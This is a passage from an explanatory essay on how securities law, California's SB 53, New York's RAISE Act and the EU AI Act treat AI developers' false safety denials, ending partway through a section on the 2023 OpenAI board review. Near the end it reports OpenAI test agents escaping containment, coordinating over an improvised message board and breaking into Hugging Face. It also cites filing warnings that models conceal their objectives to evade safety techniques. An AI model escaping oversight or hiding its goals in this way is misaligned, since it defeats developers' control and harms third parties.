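5. **Loss.** The investor lost money because of the falsehood. Having paid too much isn't enough if the price never fell when the truth came out.

Intent is usually the hardest element to prove. A 1995 law requires investors to set out facts that strongly suggest intent at the start of the case, normally before they can demand internal documents. An outsider who suspects a denial was false therefore often needs a leak, a whistleblower or a government investigation to get started.

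Section 11, the provision that makes underwriters investigate before a share sale, is much harsher on the company itself. The company is strictly liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, according to *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2025), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Investors don't have to prove intent or even carelessness. The SEC can also use parts of Section 17(a) of the same act, which require only negligence.

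| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Section 17(a)(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Investors who traded, and the SEC | Investors who bought shares issued under the registration statement | The SEC |
| Which statements | Any statement connected with trading in a security | The registration statement | Statements connected with an offer or sale of securities |
| Company's state of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant | Negligence is enough |
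| Reliance | Necessary, but courts may presume it | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary |

Suppose a company sells shares at $80 with a registration statement that falsely denies any serious safety failure, and the price has fallen to $60 by the time investors sue. Under Section 11, a buyer who still holds the shares can claim $20 a share, even if nobody at the company knew of the failure. If the company proves that a general fall in the market caused $12 of the drop, the claim falls to $8 a share. Under Rule 10b-5, the company's ignorance would normally defeat the claim.

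### Denying any reason for the trading

The leading case on materiality, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), concerned statements very close to a negative assurance. Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, began talking to Combustion Engineering about a merger in 1976. Its shares later began trading unusually heavily, and the company publicly denied three times that it knew why. In September 1978 it said that management was "unaware of any present or pending company development" that would explain the activity. In December, Basic's board approved Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

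Basic argued that merger talks could not be material until the companies had agreed on a price and a structure. The Supreme Court rejected this and told lower courts to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude. For example, if a company's shares trade at $20 and there is a 20% chance of a merger at $46, the talks are worth about $5.20 a share, over a quarter of the price. The Court set no numerical threshold, but it said courts could judge the probability from evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers.

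By the same test, an AI developer might have to treat a security failure as material if it had a 5% chance of forcing the company's main model off the market. But the test measures magnitude by importance to investors. A flaw that endangered the public but was unlikely to cost the company anything could therefore be immaterial under securities law, even if a regulator or a customer would very much want to know about it.

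The appeals court held that denying something can make it material. The Supreme Court disagreed, so a company that lies about a trivial fact doesn't violate the rule.

The Court wrote in a footnote that "no comment" is "generally the functional equivalent of silence", which is lawful unless the company has a duty to speak. It recognised that a company can reveal the truth by staying silent about only some rumours, but didn't accept this as an excuse for lying, since the company can adopt a different policy, such as never commenting on rumours.

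*Basic* also made it easier to prove reliance. The Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements about the company, so judges may presume that anyone who traded at that price relied on those statements. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the statement didn't affect the price. In a case like *Basic*, the plaintiff who had read neither of State Street's statements could have used this presumption.

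### Opinions that imply an inquiry

A company can try to avoid making a false statement of fact by saying "we believe". Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under Section 11. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It left investors three ways to challenge one:

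- The speaker didn't actually hold the opinion.
- The opinion contained a false statement of fact.
- The speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and this misled a reasonable reader.

The third is the most useful against a denial. The Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The company may be sincere, but investors would assume it had looked into the question seriously before saying so in a registration statement. The statement could also mislead if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite. But a company doesn't have to mention every doubt. It can normally leave out one junior lawyer's reservations about a practice that six senior lawyers approved.

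The sentence "We do not believe any safety issue was involved" might therefore mislead investors if the press office wrote it without asking the safety team, or if the safety team had objected. An investor would have to identify specific facts about the inquiry, such as whom the company asked or what those people said, and outsiders rarely have those facts.

The setting affects how much inquiry a reader can assume. The Court contrasted the care people expect in a registration statement with the offhand opinions of daily life. A chief executive's quick reply on social media may imply less checking, which makes it legally safer for the company but weaker as evidence. Still, posting online does not generally protect a company. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *Ninth Circuit Disclaiming Fraud Does Not Waive a Section 12(a)(2) Misstatement Claim* (2025) describes a suit over promotional statements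 for property investments, many of them on social media. The Ninth Circuit revived the suit after a lower court dismissed it, partly because it disagreed with that court's reading of *Omnicare*.

*Hunt* applied *Omnicare* to an auditor. Bloom Energy made fuel-cell generators, sold them to banks, leased them back and then leased them to customers. Bloom accounted for these deals as operating leases, which let it record revenue as soon as it sold a generator to a bank. This treatment was allowed only if, among other things, the lease covered less than 75% of the generator's remaining life. Bloom estimated that its generators would last 15 to 21 years, and its leases typically ran for six to ten. A ten-year lease covers 67% of a generator's life if the generator lasts 15 years, but 77% if it lasts only 13.

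PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audited Bloom's accounts for 2016 and 2017 and gave a clean opinion. Bloom sold shares to the public at $15 in July 2018. It later decided it should have treated some of the deals as loans, and the shares fell 13.8% the day after it revised its accounts. The investors settled with the other defendants, then argued that PwC was strictly liable for the accounts it had certified.

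The Ninth Circuit held that it wasn't. An auditor is liable under Section 11 only for its own statements, and can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. PwC's conclusion was an opinion, and so were Bloom's revenue and loss figures, which depended on a judgment about how long a new kind of machine would last. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025) notes that this was the court's first chance to apply *Omnicare* to an auditor under Section 11. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Ninth Circuit Decision Limiting Auditor Liability* (2026).

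On appeal, the investors had dropped their claim that PwC's opinion was misleading, so the decision gives little guidance on how much work an auditor must do before offering an opinion. It gives more guidance on when a reported number counts as an opinion. An AI developer that reports "three serious incidents" could argue that the figure is an opinion if deciding what counts as serious takes real judgment. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had published a definition that anyone could apply.

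### Silence and half-truths

*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) settled whether a company can violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements by saying nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary owned storage tanks, many of which held high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit that would sharply reduce demand for this oil. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%.

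Moab, an investor, argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaching such a requirement violates that part of the rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. It likened a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying he had "dessert". Section 11 is broader because it also covers omitting facts that the law required the company to include.

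The decision gives a developer with bad news a reason to say nothing. Investors have no claim under this part of the rule if the developer keeps quiet about a break-in, but they may have one if it announces that it has "resolved two minor issues" while a serious one remains open. This is bad for readers who want information, but it makes a detailed statement more credible, because the speaker took a legal risk that a silent competitor avoided.

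A warning can also be a half-truth. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. It fixed the flaw but told nobody. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in its annual report that security problems *could* harm the business, and it said in its next two quarterly reports that these risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over those reports, because a warning that something could happen can mislead people if it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

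### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's statements about its 737 MAX are the closest parallel to an AI developer's denial that anything went wrong in its safety process. The plane had a control system called MCAS that could automatically push its nose down. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) recounts the SEC's findings. Boeing wanted the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to let pilots of the older 737 switch to the new plane after a short computer course. Two of its technical employees told the FAA that MCAS would operate only at high speeds outside normal flight. Boeing then extended the system to ordinary speeds, but the employees didn't tell the FAA, and the pilots' manuals never mentioned MCAS.

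In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor data repeatedly set off MCAS. The following month, Boeing's internal safety board concluded that the system posed an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix. Senior executives, including chief executive Dennis Muilenburg, learned of this while the communications staff were preparing a press release. Some early drafts mentioned a planned software update. Muilenburg, who had complained in an email that the company was "playing defense", suggested cutting the mention of the update.

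The final release, on 27 November, didn't mention MCAS. It highlighted findings from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. Boeing also gave the public "our assurance" that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." Its share price rose 4.8% after the release.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators grounded the fleet. In April, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that "no surprise or gap" had slipped through the certification process. According to the SEC (2022), he added that Boeing had "gone back and confirmed again" that it had followed its usual steps.

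Boeing had carried out a review, and its reviewers had concluded that the certification complied with FAA regulations. But they had also found gaps in the paperwork, such as the lack of a recorded reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. They had not seen a chat message in which one of the two employees wrote of having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing's lawyers had since found the message and told Muilenburg about it, and he considered it "concerning".

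A reader of the April statement would therefore have been right to assume that a review had taken place, but would not have known what it had found or missed. Muilenburg could have said that the review found compliance with the regulations, that some records were missing, and that new evidence had raised questions about what the FAA had been told. That statement would have been less reassuring, but the reviewers' conclusion would have supported it.

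The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had been negligent in both sets of statements and had violated Sections 17(a)(2) and (3), which don't require proof of intent to deceive. These provisions apply to sales of securities, and Boeing had sold debt several times in 2019 without correcting the statements. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

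The penalty looks small beside what a company can gain from reassuring the market. Boeing had about 570 million shares at just over $300 each in November 2018, so a 4.8% rise added more than $8 billion to its value, though other news may have contributed to the rise. The Cooley PubCo account also lists much larger costs from the wider affair, including a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department over the deception of the FAA. The SEC set up a fund for investors who lost money, and its *Order Directing Disbursement of Fair Fund* (2026) came more than seven years after the press release.

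### How "no safety issue was involved" would fare

Companies sued over reassuring statements often argue that the statements were vague praise, honest opinions, or immaterial.

Courts dismiss claims based on praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A claim based on "We take safety seriously" would almost certainly be dismissed. "No safety issue was involved" is riskier for the company because it denies something specific about a particular event. Context can also make vague words more definite. Boeing's comparison of its plane with every airplane ever flown sounds like advertising, but Boeing made it a month after a crash, in response to doubts about that plane, and knew of a specific fault. Because Boeing settled, no court decided whether the SEC was right to treat the comparison as misleading.

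The opinion defence depends on what "safety issue" means. In a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, a developer can reasonably argue that its description of the reason was an opinion. That argument mostly fails if the developer's policy defines a safety incident and the event meets the definition, so its lawyers may prefer to leave the term undefined. Even then, the statement could mislead investors under *Omnicare* if the developer had made no inquiry or had ignored its own experts.

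Immateriality would be a good defence for many personnel disputes. Most investors would not value a large company differently because three employees had left, but they might if the three had been dismissed for reporting a flaw that would delay its main product. The defence is also weaker for a developer that presents safety as a reason to buy its models or shares.

If the company didn't know about the problem, it has a further defence under Rule 10b-5, because it had no intent to deceive. This defence protects companies that searched badly as well as those that searched carefully and missed something. *Omnicare* somewhat limits the protection for bad searches, since a confident statement can imply a better search than the company made. To be liable, the company must still have known, or recklessly ignored, that it was giving that impression.

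### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Rule 10b-5 already applied to Anthropic's share sales before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In 2018 the SEC used the rule against Theranos, a private company that had raised more than $700 million with false claims about its blood tests. People who buy unlisted shares normally have to prove that they heard the false statement and relied on it, because the shares have no efficient market whose price could have reflected it. Once a company's shares trade widely, thousands of investors can sue together over a denial, even if most of them never read it.

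The listing also exposed Anthropic to strict liability for its registration statement. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." It also states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so buyers can't treat the SEC's involvement as assurance that the safety claims are true.

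About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing deal with risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also says that its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could undermine that work. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Anyone who later reads that Anthropic found no sign of misalignment in a new model should consider that its detection rate may have fallen.

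Critics find the filing too reassuring. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing gives little space to the risks for everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The law partly explains that imbalance, because materiality depends on what matters to an investor. Section 11 also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because leaving out a real one can be expensive, while adding a remote one costs almost nothing. A warning in a registration statement is therefore weak evidence that the company considers the danger likely.

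A change to a warning can be more informative. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", or roughly, AI greatly speeding up AI research. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that a 2 November amendment to the company's registration statement added that it "may imminently meet" this definition. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the listing.

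If Anthropic had kept "may imminently meet" after deciding that it had met the threshold, it would have risked the same complaint as Alphabet, which described something as a possibility after it had happened. The revised statement is also a good example of an opinion that states its basis. Readers can see that it rests on forecasts rather than a measurement, and they can discount it if they doubt Anthropic's forecasts.

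As a listed company, Anthropic must also report material changes to its risk factors every quarter. If it says there were none, it will give investors the kind of negative assurance that got Alphabet into trouble.

Less formal statements now carry legal risk as well. Amodei's essay denying that any safety or security incident had prompted the pretraining delay came out on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly. If there had been such an incident, investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that Amodei knew of it or was reckless, that it was material, and that the false denial caused their losses. If Anthropic's monitoring had missed the incident, the investors would probably lose the case.

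## Laws on what AI developers say about safety

Securities law may not apply when a company misleads the public about a danger unlikely to affect its share price. California closed part of this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the idea behind the law, which is that developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the government gets powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

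### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

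The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, contains two bans on "materially false or misleading" statements:

- No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make one about whether it is implementing or complying with its own framework.

Neither ban is limited to official documents, so a blog post or an answer to a journalist could violate them. But neither applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Reasonableness depends largely on how well the developer checked, so a press officer who sincerely denies a problem without asking the safety team has acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably. SB 53 may therefore cover careless denials that Rule 10b-5 does not.

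According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception while amending the bill and also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that broke the first ban would owe nothing under it.

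"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
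- evading the control of its developer or user.

A false claim that a chatbot never gives teenagers harmful advice would normally fall outside this definition, however much parents relied on it.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an article on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The *Macquarie* decision creates a similar incentive in securities law. SB 53 weakens the incentive by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers can still stay silent about events between releases, and most denials concern those events.

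### Three denials under the California wording

Suppose a large developer makes three false statements. The first is "The dismissal had nothing to do with safety." SB 53 probably doesn't cover this, because the statement is about why the company dismissed someone, not what its models might do. If that person was in charge of testing for biological weapons risks, the Attorney General could argue that the dismissal was part of managing catastrophic risk. That argument would be stronger if the company had also said that the person raised no concerns about those tests.

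The second is "No incident prompted the delay." Whether the ban covers this depends on the incident. It would probably cover the denial if a model had escaped the developer's control in a way that could have led to a billion-dollar cyberattack, but it would not if an employee had leaked customer records. A break-in that did little damage is harder to classify. The developer could say it never posed a risk on the required scale, and the Attorney General could reply that any failure to contain a model is relevant to how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the developer's monitoring had missed the incident, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on that monitoring.

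Readers can't check such a denial against official records. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

SB 53 most clearly covers the third statement, "No required safety review was skipped before the release." If the developer skipped a review that its framework required, this is a false statement about compliance. Skipping the review was also a violation, so the developer could owe up to $1 million for that and up to another $1 million for the false statement. It could defend the statement by showing that someone had checked a record that seemed complete but turned out to be wrong.

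If an internal checklist required the review but the framework did not, the second ban would not apply, and the Attorney General would have to show that the statement was misleading about catastrophic risk or its management. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks short and vague. They may also change their frameworks, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a developer deleted a review from its framework a week before a launch, the public might not find out until three weeks after the launch.

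### Employees who could contradict a denial

A company's employees are the people most likely to know that its denial is false. Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Because the act bans misleading statements, this protects a safety engineer who tells the Attorney General that the company lied about its framework. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company lied. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

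These rules also provide a way to test a company's denial of a motive, which the ban on misleading statements barely covers. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that a protected report probably contributed to it, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons, and repeating its press statement would not be enough.

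The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects others. It also covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate, not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, and this part of the act probably would not protect such communications on their own.

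Contracts can also keep employees quiet. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused, although his shares were worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's shares and dropped the clauses from its standard agreements. While such terms bound former employees, their failure to contradict a company denial was very weak evidence that the denial was true.

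SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but not contracts that stop them from talking to the press. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would make restrictive agreements unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in Congress in mid-2026.

### New York and the European Union

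New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version banned developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's wording instead. A careless denial to a reporter could violate the final text but would not have violated the first version. However, the rewrite also removed a ban on retaliating against employees, who must now rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

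The EU's AI Act prohibits companies from giving the regulator misleading information, but it has no general rule against misleading press statements about safety. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 101 lets it fine them for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response. EU consumer law prohibits misleading marketing, but a company's denial about a dismissal or a delay may not count as marketing.

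| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Statements covered | Any about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | The same | Information the Commission has requested |
| Honest mistakes | Excused if reasonable | Excused if reasonable | Punishable if negligent |
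| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

The penalties differ greatly. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for misleading the Commission. Since August, the Commission has also been able to examine a model itself, order a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

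A developer's legal risk from a false assurance therefore depends on who receives it. The AI Act imposes no penalty on a developer for wrongly telling a newspaper that it had no serious incidents. If the developer gives the Commission the same answer to a formal request, it can be penalized if the answer is wrong, so it has a strong reason to look for incidents first. A customer or journalist could usefully ask whether the developer has made the same statement to a regulator that can punish it for an error.

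### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, lists the release among its reasons for doubting that the company follows its own rules consistently.

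In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down" compared with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the older one also covers models used inside the company. Under the new framework, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control.

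Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that in September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its next three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI had assessed the last two under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

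It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, so the dispute is about what OpenAI had to do. If it assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 appears to require a summary of the results in its public reports. If it never assigned them, it seems not to have followed its framework. OpenAI's best defense is probably that its Preparedness assessments served the same purpose, but this is hard to argue for loss of control if the Midas Project is right about what those assessments cover. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

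OpenAI's reply is also a statement about compliance, so the ban might apply to it. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI would need to show that its confidence was sincere and reasonable. A written legal analysis from before the releases would help it show both.

### State investigations after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was close to the kind of event that California's SB 53 was meant to address, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic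 risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. A developer could therefore have truthfully said that it had no "critical safety incident" to report, even though its models had broken into another company.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

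State attorneys general meanwhile turned to older consumer protection laws. In August, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve its documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

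California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers statements likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive. The state doesn't have to connect those statements to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

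The complaint alleges in part that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed signs" that agents (models acting on their own) had already escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew enough to doubt its own assurance, and if it missed them, its monitoring was too weak to support that assurance.

OpenAI's account contains some evidence for each. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company's technical report describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. OpenAI wrote that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", which suggests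 it regards the failure as an honest misjudgment. The court would have to compare the dates and wording of OpenAI's public assurances with what the staff who received those alerts knew. Subpoenas can obtain the staff's internal messages, which readers of the original assurances never had.

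## OpenAI's 2023 denial and the later record

Most denials by AI developers are hard to assess because the evidence behind them never becomes public. Brad Lightcap's memo about Sam Altman's dismissal is an exception. Since November 2023, a law firm has reviewed the dismissal, two of the directors who voted for it have explained their votes, and several of the people involved have testified under oath.

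OpenAI's board announced on Friday 17 November that Altman was leaving because he was "not consistently candid" with it. In a memo the next morning, Lightcap ruled out "anything related to" safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. But according to the text Axios printed, he also wrote that executives were talking to the board "to try to better understand the reasons" for its decision, so he couldn't yet say definitively that safety played no part.

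The board had just made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Yet she later testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she didn't have one, Lightcap probably didn't either. He was also trying to calm a frightened staff, and told them that the company's position "remains extremely strong". An executive trying to reassure staff would want to say there was no safety problem whether or not there was one.

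The directors were vaguer. In a memo that weekend, quoted in Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), they wrote that Altman had lost their trust and that the board had to remove him to preserve its ability to do its job and advance OpenAI's mission. They cited no specific incidents. Their public statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, describes that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can) "benefits all humanity." None of this mentions a safety problem, but overseeing safety was a large part of the job the directors said they could no longer do.

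### Shear's narrower denial

Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, announced on Monday 20 November that he had become interim chief executive. In a postscript, Shear (2023) wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that."

Shear's post rules out much less than Lightcap did. Directors can stop believing what a chief executive tells them about safety without ever having a specific disagreement with him about it. But Shear wrote the post at one in the morning after a day of meetings, and it would be a mistake to read too much into the word "specific". The phrase "completely different" also suggests that he meant to rule out safety more broadly.

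Shear had a better basis for his denial than Lightcap. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, so he had at least asked the people whose motives he was describing. But he didn't say what the reasoning was, and several people replying to his post asked. Other reports suggested that the board removed Altman over oversight. According to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted for the removal, reportedly told staff that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development.

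Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to look into the whole process and "generate a full report." Altman returned as chief executive within days, and a new board took over the investigation.

### The law firm's review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that concerns about "product safety or security" had not led the board to remove Altman, and neither had worries about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman.

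The summary also contains criticism of the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons, though this finding received less attention. It means the directors believed Altman had been less than candid and acted on that belief, not that they were right. OpenAI's summary doesn't specify what they thought he had not been candid about. If it included safety reviews, the decision could have had a good deal to do with safety even though no director was worried about a particular product.

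The review is far better evidence of the directors' motives than Lightcap's memo. The investigators could compare what the directors said afterwards with what they had written beforehand. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, had also voted to remove Altman and was still on the board when it unanimously backed him after the review. D'Angelo would have known if OpenAI's summary had badly misdescribed the old board's reasons, and he was well placed to object.

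However, the public has only the client's summary of what the lawyers found. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, it found that the review never produced a written report. The firm had briefed the committee orally. Altman told the magazine he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received these briefings. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", and some board members said doubts about the review could lead to another investigation.

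Mowshowitz calls the review "mostly fake" and reads the article as showing that the new directors limited it to possible crimes so they could clear Altman. OpenAI's special committee, by contrast, said it gave WilmerHale "the resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review", and that the firm examined management and governance issues, including some the old board had never raised. The published findings do go beyond crimes, covering trust, haste and the fairness of the process. A company facing lawsuits may also avoid a written report simply because its opponents could try to obtain it.

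Complaints about the review's scope began before it ended. *An OA update*, a forum post from early 2024, repeated hearsay that the investigators were looking only at the dismissal and weren't offering witnesses confidentiality. If this is true, the review could still have established why four directors acted, but employees who had seen Altman mislead people might not have risked telling the investigators.

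The lack of a written report matters most because it leaves the origin of the phrase "product safety" unclear. The lawyers could have chosen it because they had found other kinds of safety concern, or OpenAI could have loosely paraphrased a broader finding. A later director could quickly settle the question by reading a written report.

### What the dismissed board said

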